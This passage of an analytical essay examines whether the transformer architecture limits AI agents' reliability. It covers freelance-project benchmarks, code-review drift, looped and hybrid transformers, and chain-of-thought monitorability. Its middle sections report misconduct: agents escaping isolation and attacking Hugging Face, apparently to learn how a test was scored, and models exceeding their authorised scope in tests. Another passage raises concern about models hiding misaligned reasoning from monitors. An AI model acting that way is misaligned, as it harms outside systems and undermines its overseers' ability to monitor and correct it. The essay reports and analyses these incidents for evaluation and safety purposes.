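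Testing a model without chain of thought or tools comes closer to measuring the network itself. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put Astra's 50% horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes under roughly these conditions. The same researchers had earlier predicted only that such horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028. Astra improved particularly on tasks that need many sequential steps, which would be expected if it loops its layers. But better training could have had a similar effect, and Astra had nearly saturated the test.

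A fairer comparison would be to train a standard transformer and an alternative on the same data, give them the same harness, and run both repeatedly on the same tasks at several lengths. If the alternative's success rate fell more slowly with length, even after both models had learned to check their work, that would be good evidence that the transformer architecture limits reliability on long tasks.

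## What happens when agents are given real work

Most of the tests so far could score an agent's result automatically and limited what the agent could access. Real work often has neither feature. A client may reject work that passes every automatic check, and an agent may be able to reach systems it has no permission to use. Evidence from real work is closer to what a buyer needs, but it is harder to interpret because the results usually depend on the people around the agent as well as the agent.

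### Would a client accept it?

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, and had AI agents redo them. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including product design, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Each includes the brief, the input files and the work the professional delivered. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few took more than 100 hours or cost over $10,000.

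Three evaluators compare the agent's files with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. They agree 94.4% of the time. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could satisfy a checklist and still fall below professional standards. Greg Brockman described the same difficulty in training models on results that are hard to grade.

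In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%) to this standard. Those six were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, so Manus had mostly managed the cheaper ones. Many of the failures were basic. Evaluators found missing parts in 35.7% of the agents' deliverables and corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%. Some agents delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents' inability to check their own work, especially when checking meant looking around a 3D model or playing a game.

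Scores have risen quickly since then:

| Agent | Projects completed to the client's standard |
|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

Early reports, such as The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, put Fable 5's score at 16.1%. The leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* has no confidence intervals, but 38 successes in 240 projects would have a 95% interval of about 12% to 21%. All of these models came out before GPT-6 Astra, so the best current score may be much higher.

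Part of the rise came from the harness. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the three newest models had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved it or the project reached its spending limit. That limit was $30 at launch and rose to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. The improvement therefore reflects the models and the better harness together, and it doesn't separate the effect of either from that of the architecture.

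An agent that succeeds on 16% of projects could still be useful to a client who checks everything. Evaluators needed 11.4 minutes on average to judge a deliverable, so a client would spend about 72 minutes checking for each acceptable project, while a professional took a median of 11.5 hours to make one. That estimate favors the agent, because the evaluators could compare its work with the professional's version and a real client couldn't. A client who didn't check would receive about five unacceptable projects for every acceptable one and wouldn't know which were which.

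The Center for AI Safety had another model check the agents' work. This automated judge opened the files in real applications, and the Center adjusted its threshold so that it passed about as much of the older agents' work as people did. It was far too lenient on newer agents, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people accepted 6.25%. Even if the judge passed every project that people accepted, people had rejected nearly two thirds of the projects it passed. It ranked the agents in roughly the right order, so it can help a developer track progress, but a client couldn't rely on it to approve a particular job.

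In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had to produce a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. It supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. Anyone who looked only at the picture would probably have approved the work. Automation can be trusted only if people can detect its failures, and this one was visible only to someone who opened the model in the right program.

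Success rates on these projects didn't fall as the human working time rose, unlike on the software tasks METR uses to measure time horizons. Agents took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours, but they couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music. If accumulated errors were the main obstacle, agents should have done worse on longer projects. They seem to have failed more often because they lacked a particular skill, such as operating visual software.

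A high score on these projects still wouldn't mean that an agent could take over a profession. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. The collection leaves out work that requires talking to the client or cooperating with a team. It also leaves out back-end software development, where agents might have done well, because evaluators couldn't easily judge it on their platform. The selection could therefore make agents look either better or worse than they would across all remote work.

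### More code than products

Software developers have used agents more than almost any other group. They save their changes in small units called commits and submit finished work as a pull request, which colleagues can review before it enters the main code. A release is a version packaged for users.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub and compared their work before and after they adopted AI tools. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because by the time of the study many apparent non-users could have been using AI privately. The effects of autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together were as follows:

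| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The increase is smaller at each later stage, and use doesn't increase at all. In four marketplaces for apps and other software, the number of new products mostly rose, but total use of new products in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. A growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience.

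Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with the idea of weak links. Each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort, and more code is of limited use if the same people have to review and release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which measures how easily one ingredient can replace the other. A value of zero would mean that code and human effort were useful only in fixed proportions. If both ingredients start at 1 and, for illustration, have equal weight, the output of a single stage is

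$$Y=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3}+\tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where $X$ is the code coming in and $H$ is human effort. The exponent is $-3$ because $1-1/0.25=-3$. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. An unlimited amount of code, with the same human effort, raises it by only 26%.

Part of this gap probably exists because people can't trust agents. Demirer and colleagues say the bottleneck could ease if AI tools wrote code that needed less review. But even perfectly reliable agents wouldn't create demand for apps that nobody needs, and people may take time to discover new apps. The study also covers mainly public projects and measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads, so it provides little evidence about software that companies write for their own use.

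*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a business software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

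| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a comment written by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company roughly met its target, with 2.09 times as many pull requests per developer. The main estimate of AI's effect by He and colleagues is smaller, at 1.46 times, because it removes changes that affected everyone in the same month. Two other, more cautious methods gave even smaller estimates, one of which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Developers didn't seem to be splitting their work into smaller pull requests to meet the target, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

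Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. This qualifies Brockman's claim that OpenAI has caught up on the messy code of real companies. But the older repositories also used older technology, which may explain the difference instead of their age, and the study ended before the summer and autumn models were released.

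The share of pull requests reviewed by people fell because reviewers couldn't keep up. The number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. On these figures, roughly nine times as many changes a month entered the code without any human review. People commented on more pull requests than before, but the total grew faster. Late in the study, the company began letting software approve some changes.

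The visible damage was small. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results favour the agents, and perhaps the automated reviewers too. But developers can't reverse a faulty change until someone notices the defect, and the company may have given AI the safer tasks. He and colleagues found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality, but they say their measures are coarse and can't rule out some loss of quality.

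Open-source projects show some of the same drift. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by people and AI closed without an explicit review. Among these, changes from people with little responsibility for the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 AI developers and other organisations and found a smaller difference. People still reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. The gap disappeared when every contributor was given equal weight, which suggests that a few very active people caused it. For contributors the study calls fleet operators, the review rate was already only about 50% before agents arrived, and it then fell below 30%.

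These teams have started to hand over work without checking it, which is the outward sign of trusted automation. A company has evidence for its trust if it stopped checking because thousands of audited changes were sound, but not if it stopped because its reviewers were exhausted, even if the agents happen to be good enough.

### Research tasks that needed a hand

Many success rates also don't show how much human help the agents received. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which works under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But according to the technology site Help Net Security, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully had needed human intervention.

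OpenAI later estimated that in October, agents succeeded on 35% of tasks of that length. If people still intervened more than half the time and the 35% includes successes with help, agents completed fewer than 18% of such tasks alone. This figure is rough because it combines data from different months and treats all help alike. Telling an agent which file to use is very different from noticing that its experiment is meaningless. A buyer judging an agent for unsupervised work would need to know how often people stepped in and what would have happened if they hadn't.

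### Agents that went beyond their task

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability, a large group of them went far outside the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that the attack's main purpose seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than stealing the answers.

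OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond its intended scope. *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI is describing its own new product, and even zero cases in 100 runs would be compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

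A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute ranked the two models in the opposite order. TNW reported in September that a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The test was a simulation, so no real systems were harmed.

The two results don't necessarily contradict each other, because the institute's figure depends on ability as well as restraint. The chance that an agent completes a forbidden action is the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. To use invented numbers, an older model that tries in 60% of runs and succeeds in a tenth of those attempts would complete the action in 6% of runs. A newer model that tries half as often but nearly always succeeds would complete it in almost 30%, which makes it more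 dangerous to leave unsupervised despite its better judgement.

A more capable agent can be less trustworthy, because a weak agent usually has to stop when it is blocked, while a stronger one may find a way round, including one its user never thought to forbid. Concealment is another concern. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that METR was reassured that OpenAI seemed to be detecting misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour at odds with what its developers intended, but warned that future models might get better at hiding it.

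OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model, but the improvement apparently didn't carry over to the next version. At the end of September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision is evidence that the model had a problem and that tests can catch such problems before customers do. It also supports Pan and colleagues' argument that evidence of reliability expires when the model changes.

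All these agents were transformers, as far as outsiders know, but that doesn't show that the transformer caused their behavior. Training that rewards a high score may teach any kind of network to get that score by whatever means work. If METR is right about the purpose of the Hugging Face attack, the agents were doing much the same thing. The software around the agents was supposed to isolate them from each other and from outside systems, and it failed.

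OpenAI's own figures are also evidence against a fixed defect in the architecture. The rate of overstepping fell from 48% to zero between two models released within months of each other, which would be hard to explain if transformers were bound to overstep. Astra may have a looped design, so the architecture may also have changed, but better training is the simpler explanation because repeating layers gives a model no obvious reason to follow its instructions.

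The architecture is still a reasonable concern. A transformer reads its instructions, its user's files and any text it finds along the way as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in the basic design marks some of them as binding. Training can teach the model to give some text priority, but can't guarantee that it always will. A different design might enforce the distinction, but to show that it would have prevented these incidents, someone would have to train it with the same rewards, give it the same opportunities and find that it stayed within bounds. In the meantime, the harness can enforce the most important limits, such as a cap on payments.

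### A taxi without a driver

Waymo has gone further than most companies in removing the human operator, running taxis with nobody at the wheel in parts of several American cities. Its system's 200 million miles of driving don't by themselves establish that it is safer than human drivers. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so a comparison of fatal crashes would depend on a handful of events. Injuries and minor collisions are common enough to give a clearer answer, provided the human drivers in the comparison used similar roads.

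Waymo is also a poor test of the transformer. Its cars rely on cameras, radar, laser sensors and detailed maps as well as learned models, so their success can't be credited to one type of network. We can learn more from how the company introduced its service. It chose the areas where its cars would operate, tested them there with human drivers ready to take over, and later removed the drivers. When a car can't determine how to proceed, it can usually slow down or pull over, and it can request guidance from remote staff.

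The restricted area and the option of stopping probably contributed as much to this trust as the model's quality did. Restricting the area allows developers to test most of what the car will meet, and stopping limits the harm when something unexpected happens. But a stopped car can block a road or an ambulance, and even a familiar street can produce a situation that no test included. The freelance projects have no such boundary, because every client asks for something different. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to stay within a boundary, but they were able to cross it.

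Paying invoices is closer to driving the taxi. A company could limit its agent to known suppliers and modest amounts, compare its decisions with a clerk's on the same invoices for several months, and have it hold any payment it flags as doubtful. Holding a payment for a day is usually safer than stopping a car in traffic. The agent would still have to identify which invoices to hold, and an inflated bill from a familiar supplier may look normal.

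## How much changes to the transformer have gained

Sam Altman expects the next architecture to improve on the transformer by as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a fixed-size memory from each token to the next. Researchers have estimated how much the transformer improved on the LSTM, which gives some idea of how much another improvement like it would gain. Developers have also made smaller changes to the transformer. The two most important are replacing some of the attention layers and running the same layers more than once.

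### From the LSTM to the transformer

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms let a developer in 2023 pretrain a language model to the same loss with one 22,000th of the computing power needed in 2012. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which algorithmic changes were responsible.

They trained three families of small models, with up to 29 million parameters. The first were LSTMs and the second were modern transformers. The third were "retro" transformers, in which the team undid four improvements made after 2017, such as newer ways of marking word order and of scaling the numbers between layers. The difference between the LSTMs and the retro transformers is roughly what the 2017 design contributed, and the difference between the retro and modern transformers is what those later improvements added.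 For each family, the team fitted a curve

$$L = 1.9 + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and 1.9 is the loss that no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. A larger $\alpha$ means that extra computing power lowers the loss faster. It was 0.067 for the LSTMs, 0.089 for the retro transformers and 0.093 for the modern ones.

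Because the exponents differ, the transformer's advantage grows with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a modern transformer to get within 3.4 of the minimum loss, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. On the fitted curves, every tenfold increase in the transformer's computing power multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. The retro and modern transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the later improvements help by about the same factor at any scale.

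Extending the curves to the budgets of 2023 gives this breakdown:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| The other changes counted, including mixtures of experts | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

(The gains multiply, so the shares are on a logarithmic scale.)

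The 352 is a rough figure because it extrapolates to the 2023 budget, which is tens of thousands of times larger than any the team used. If the difference between the exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860 times, even with the curves fixed to the measured results at small scale. The team also concedes that there might be better settings for LSTMs, which few people have tried to scale up. But the transformer and the better balance between model size and data together made up most of the gain for every change to the exponents the team tried, so that finding is more trustworthy than the 352.

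Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may depend on rare new architectures rather than on many small refinements. That is plausible, but they found only one architectural step of this size in 11 years, which is very little evidence of how often such steps occur.

Their result is more informative about how hard a new architecture might be to recognise. At the smallest scale they tested, the transformer and all the later improvements were together worth less than a factor of eight. A laboratory that had compared the designs only at that size would have seen a useful gain, but little sign of how much larger it would become. Laboratories might therefore have to train several candidates at great expense before they could tell which one to keep, which makes Scott Alexander's few months of confusion look even more optimistic.

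The study also measures only how much compute a model needs to learn to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, although it cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved them as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining would have. By that estimate, this change in training gained more than any change in the table except the transformer itself. The study does not measure whether two models with the same loss are equally dependable, which a buyer of trusted automation would want to know.

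### Replacing some of the attention

Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts because the model compares each token's query with the key of every earlier token. A text of $n$ tokens takes about $n^2/2$ comparisons per head, or 50 million for 10,000 tokens and 5 billion for 100,000. The model also has to keep all the earlier keys and values in memory, in the KV cache.

Hybrid models avoid much of this cost by using a fixed-size running state in some layers. In the simplest version, called linear attention, the layer drops the softmax and adds every key and value to a single matrix $S$:

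$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t^{T} v_t, \qquad o_t = q_t S_t$$

Here $q_t$, $k_t$ and $v_t$ are the query, key and value of token $t$, written as rows, and $o_t$ is the output. With the invented numbers used earlier for "Pay the invoice", the query at "invoice" has scores of 4, 0 and 2 with the three keys. The output is 4 × (10, 0) + 0 × (5, 5) + 2 × (0, 10) = (40, 20). Dividing by the total score of 6 gives (6.7, 3.3), close to the (7.1, 2.9) from ordinary attention.

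The matrix $S$ doesn't grow with the text. If keys and values have 128 numbers each, $S$ has 16,384 numbers per head. Ordinary attention keeps 256 numbers per head for every token, which comes to 25.6 million after 100,000 tokens. The work per token also stays constant, so a text ten times as long takes ten times as much work, instead of a hundred times as much with ordinary attention.

Replacing attention with a running state makes recall less exact. A query retrieves a stored value without interference only if that value's key is at right angles to all the others, and a space of 128 dimensions has room for only 128 such keys. Beyond that, retrieved values come back mixed with parts of others. If an agent has read a ledger of 5,000 invoices and needs the amount on one of them, an attention layer can look back at the exact row, but a running state may have mixed that amount with others. Newer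 versions erase an old entry before writing a new one, or let old entries fade, which uses the space better but doesn't add any.

Developers therefore keep full attention in some layers. Only 24 of Kimi K3's 93 layers use full attention, so the model's cache should be about a quarter of the size it would be if all 93 did, assuming each layer stores the same amount. In those 24 layers, computation still grows with the square of the text's length.

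For its 2025 technical report on Kimi Linear, Moonshot AI trained a hybrid model and a full-attention model with the same recipe. Each had 48 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion were active. The hybrid had three running-state layers for every attention layer. Moonshot reported that the hybrid scored better, needed up to 75% less cache and produced text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context.

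MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had the opposite experience. It used a hybrid design at the start of 2025 but went back to full attention for its M2 model that autumn. It said that the hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the standard tests, but that larger versions were weaker at reasoning that combined several pieces of information. The two companies used different kinds of running state, so both could be right, although each was explaining its own product.

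The 2026 comparison in the K2-Horizon report, involving a modified attention layer, also found a gain mainly in efficiency. Reducing the compute needed for long contexts could still make an agent somewhat more reliable by letting it keep more of the ledger in view and check its work more often. But MiniMax's account suggests that standard tests can miss what a more efficient design loses.

### Using the same layers twice

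A looped transformer keeps ordinary attention but uses each layer more than once. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, describes a small open model of this kind. The model runs each token through its 22 layers twice before computing the scores for the next token, where an ordinary model would run it through once. The second pass takes the output of the first as its input and uses the same weights, so each token goes through 44 layer applications.

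In the first pass, layer 1 works on raw embeddings, while in the second it works on vectors that already carry information about the context. Its keys and values therefore differ between passes, and the model has to store both sets. Raschka explains that looping therefore saves memory for weights, but not computation or cache, compared with a network of 44 separate layers. The Nanbeige team tried sharing one cache between the two passes, which halved the cache's size but made the model perform worse.

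The extra memory can be a problem on small machines. Halloran (2026) found in *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon* that reusing the layers effectively doubled the peak memory for attention. He had to process prompts in pieces to make the model usable for agent tasks on an Apple computer. This allowed 2.7 times as much context on a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory.

*Nanbeige4.2-3B* reports that the model beats some models three or four times its size on agent tasks. The model also scored 63.8 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 47.6 for the team's previous base model of the same size. But the team had also expanded and improved the training data, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the loop. More than two passes brought little further gain, slowed training a lot and made it less stable.

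Other looped models use their layers more often:

| Model | Layers stored | Layer applications per token | Weights saved, compared with separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | 44 | 50% |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 48 | 192 | 75% |
| Huginn, with 32 loops | 8 | 132 | 94% |

ByteDance's Ouro runs its whole stack of layers four times. A learned exit gate is meant to let it stop early on easy tokens, but Raschka notes that the released software computes all four passes anyway. Huginn, a research model with 3.5 billion parameters, loops only its middle four layers and lets the user choose the number of loops. Its score on a test of everyday common sense levelled off after about eight loops, while its scores on mathematics and programming kept rising.

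Mixture-of-Recursions, a design from 2025, has a small router that decides how many times each token goes through the shared layers. A comma might go through once and the answer to a sum three times. In its designers' tests, which gave every model the same computing budget, an ordinary transformer did best at the smallest size, 135 million parameters. At larger sizes Mixture-of-Recursions matched the transformer and often did better, especially on smaller budgets. On the largest budget the results were very close. Part of its gain came from skipping work on some tokens, which let it train on more text within the same budget.

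Looping seems to help reasoning more than knowledge. Raschka describes experiments from June 2025 in which repeating layers hardly changed how many facts a model could store but improved its answers to multi-step maths problems. This makes sense because a loop adds computation steps without adding anywhere to store facts. The result also fits the earlier finding that a transformer with shared weights can answer two-step questions that an ordinary one gets wrong.

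### Does looping save computing power?

In the Fortune article *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, Kahn (2026) reports that looped transformers can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. This seems to contradict Raschka, who says that running 22 layers twice takes about as much computing power as running 44 layers once.

Raschka is right about how much computation each token takes. Kahn doesn't name the studies behind his figure, but it is close to the saving in weights. Using each layer twice saves half of the weights, and using each layer ten times saves 90%. A looped model can also match an ordinary model with several times as many parameters, and I suspect Kahn read that as a saving in computation. A looped model might save computation by writing fewer reasoning tokens before it answers, but that is a different saving and would depend on the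 task.

A fair test has to give both designs the same amount of computation. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, did this by keeping the depth at 20 layer applications. An ordinary model had 20 separate layers, while a model with four loops had two separate layers at each end and a block of four in the middle that ran four times. They estimated the number of parameters that each looped model was effectively worth as

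$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = N_{\mathrm{once}} + r^{0.46} N_{\mathrm{rec}}$$

where $N_{\mathrm{once}}$ counts the parameters used once, $N_{\mathrm{rec}}$ those in the loop, and $r$ is the number of loops. Four loops make the repeated layers worth about 1.9 times their number, but cost four times as much to run. So a looped model with 410 million parameters did as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but cost as much to train as one with a billion. On these terms looping loses.

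*SMELT* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and elsewhere, reaches the opposite result for mixtures of experts. A looped model that uses the same amount of computation as an unlooped one has to be smaller in some other way, and in a transformer without experts this means fewer parameters. A mixture of experts can make up for the lost parameters by adding experts, which adds little computation because only a few of them run for each token. In one example, the team ran the middle 6 of 12 layers twice, cut the length of each token's vector from 1,280 to 1,056 to offset the extra computation, and raised the number of experts per layer from 192 to 288. Computation, total parameters and cache all stayed within 4% of the unlooped model's.

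The looped models reached the same loss with 6.8% to 18% less training computation. They also beat their unlooped counterparts in 83 of 96 comparisons across a broad set of tests. Running the layers three or four times was worse than running them twice, because each extra pass forced the team to make the model thinner. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) also settled on two passes for their 20-billion-parameter model in *Loop the Loopies!*, and report beating ordinary transformers trained with the same computing budget.

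These results suggest that looping gives a small but real gain to the kind of model that most leading developers now build. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train notable models grows about fourfold each year, so an 18% saving equals about seven weeks of growth. The *SMELT* team trained each model only once and used much less computing power than a leading laboratory would, so the gain could be larger or smaller in a model like Astra. Neither team's main results address whether a looped agent makes fewer serious mistakes or gives the same answer every time.

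### What is known about Astra

According to Infobae's *Por qué Astra, la nueva IA de OpenAi, preocupa a expertos* (2026), The Information reported on 1 September that Astra loops its layers. It also reported that OpenAI was limiting its use of the technique and expected the model's chain of thought to remain readable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on X that the reporting was confused. He wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

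Pachocki's statement limits how deep Astra can be but doesn't show whether the model loops. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth. If GPT-4 had 120 layers, for example, Astra could have up to 240 layer applications. That could mean 240 separate layers, 120 layers used twice, or 80 used three times. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an online essay from the day after the report, guesses three or four loops.

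Kahn wrote that Pachocki had promised more details of the architecture. In November, OpenAI published a study of how architecture and other factors affect the readability of a model's reasoning. According to Inc. Russia, it covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The study's summary mentions "some architectural changes" without linking any to Astra. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* treats it as settled that OpenAI changed its architecture so that models can think for longer before each token. That is probably true, but the number of loops, the layers involved and the effect on performance are still unconfirmed.

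Even if Astra were confirmed to use a loop, that wouldn't show that looping made it good. Only OpenAI could test that, by training the same model without the loop on the same data. Astra also had new training, and Raschka points to reports that OpenAI bought tens of thousands of Macs for models to practise on during reinforcement learning, which would help explain why Astra is so much better at operating a computer. If looping saves a large model about as much as it saved the *SMELT* models, it can account for only a small part of Astra's improvement. The best evidence for a larger effect is still Astra's long time horizon without a chain of thought, though better training could explain that too.

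### Less reasoning in readable text

An ordinary transformer can't take more steps in sequence than it has layers unless it writes out a chain of thought. Long reasoning therefore has to pass through text at some point, which a person or another program can read. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a plan that takes 1,000 layers of processing. A 100-layer model would have to write something down about ten times along the way. If looping doubled the model's depth, it would need to only about five times.

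This matters for trust because a chain of thought can reveal what an agent is trying to do before it acts. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, told Kahn that reading chains of thought was one of the few ways OpenAI and outside investigators could work out what happened in the Hugging Face attack. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) had called this kind of monitoring imperfect but promising in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, and asked developers to consider how their design decisions might weaken it. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki was a co-author of that paper.

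Most of the researchers who objected in September were more worried about Astra's successors than about Astra itself. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, said he didn't know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, but that OpenAI could now increase the looping enormously. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt wrote that OpenAI might have set the number of loops low for now, but could perhaps raise it with little or no retraining. Huginn, which ran with up to 64 loops, is evidence that the number can be adjustable in this way. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged Pachocki to help write an industry standard.

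Raschka replies that reusing layers doesn't itself suppress the written reasoning. It adds hidden computation before each token, but so does making a model bigger, and few people objected to that. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna writes about 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar results, and nobody treats Sol as dangerously opaque for writing less. More capable models may write less because they make fewer mistakes that need correcting.

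I think this reply works for Astra, if Pachocki's figure is right. A model with 32 layers run twice performs no more hidden steps than a model with 64 layers run once. But the reply doesn't address how easily a developer could increase the number of loops. Adding layers makes a model slower and more expensive to train, which has kept networks fairly shallow. A developer might be able to add loops after training, paying only to run them.

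So far, the research gives developers little reason to use many loops. Huginn's training averaged 32 loops, but Ouro used four, and the larger Loopie and *SMELT* models did best with two. These results come mostly from pretraining on a fixed budget, though, and a company that cared more about solving hard problems than about cost might choose more loops.

A factor of two may also be less reassuring than it sounds. The essay on Astra's architecture cites research on open models which found that models with about 30% more layers could do tasks twice as long without writing out their reasoning. If that trend held up to twice the depth, the tasks would be about six times as long. The researchers weren't confident in the precise number, and repeated layers should add less than new ones. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher quoted in the same essay, says experts in circuit complexity told him that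 a limit on depth has to be very low to rule out much.

A different kind of recurrence would be more worrying. In a study from August 2026, researchers fed the top layer's result for one token directly into the bottom layer for the next, a design they call a full-bandwidth transformer. Reasoning in such a model could continue from token to token without having to pass through text, so the number of layers would no longer limit it. In a model with a billion parameters, this design shortened the written reasoning on maths problems without reducing accuracy, but the shortening disappeared after further training to follow instructions. OpenAI has denied that Astra is moving to reasoning without natural language.

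Pachocki agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring is fragile and getting harder, but attributed this to "reasons not contingent on architecture changes". A later study by Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), partly supports him. It examined two warning signs: how much a model can work out without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. It found that models can do more without a chain of thought when pretraining makes them better at predicting text, and that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control. But it also found that some architectural changes increase what a model can do without a chain of thought, so architecture does appear to be part of the problem.

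Both signs are indirect. Inc. Russia reports that in separate tests, models with more control over their written reasoning were no better at getting past a monitor. OpenAI still concludes that as models become more capable, they will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning. In Astra's system card, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI had already acknowledged some decline in monitorability compared with Sol, which it associated mostly with shorter and less informative reasoning.

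Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Understanding AI reported that they had been raising concerns about whether the reasoning of OpenAI's models would stay readable. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had co-written the 2025 paper. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, which the researchers dispute.

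A company that uses such a model to pay invoices can't read most of its reasoning, because OpenAI has hidden it from customers since its first reasoning model. The company relies on OpenAI's monitoring to detect when an agent decides to approve a payment for a bad reason. Choosing a smaller model that reasons at greater length could help keep that monitoring useful. Inc. Russia describes earlier OpenAI research in which such models sometimes matched larger ones that reasoned more briefly. The smaller models were easier to monitor but needed more computing power. The added cost could be reasonable for 1,000 invoices a month but much harder to accept for a service that handles millions of requests.

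## World models, learning after training and other alternatives

Looped layers and running states change how a transformer computes each token. Other researchers want to change what a model learns to predict, or to let it keep learning after release. Several describe their work as a break with the transformer, though many of their systems still consist mostly of transformer layers.

### Predicting a description instead of pixels

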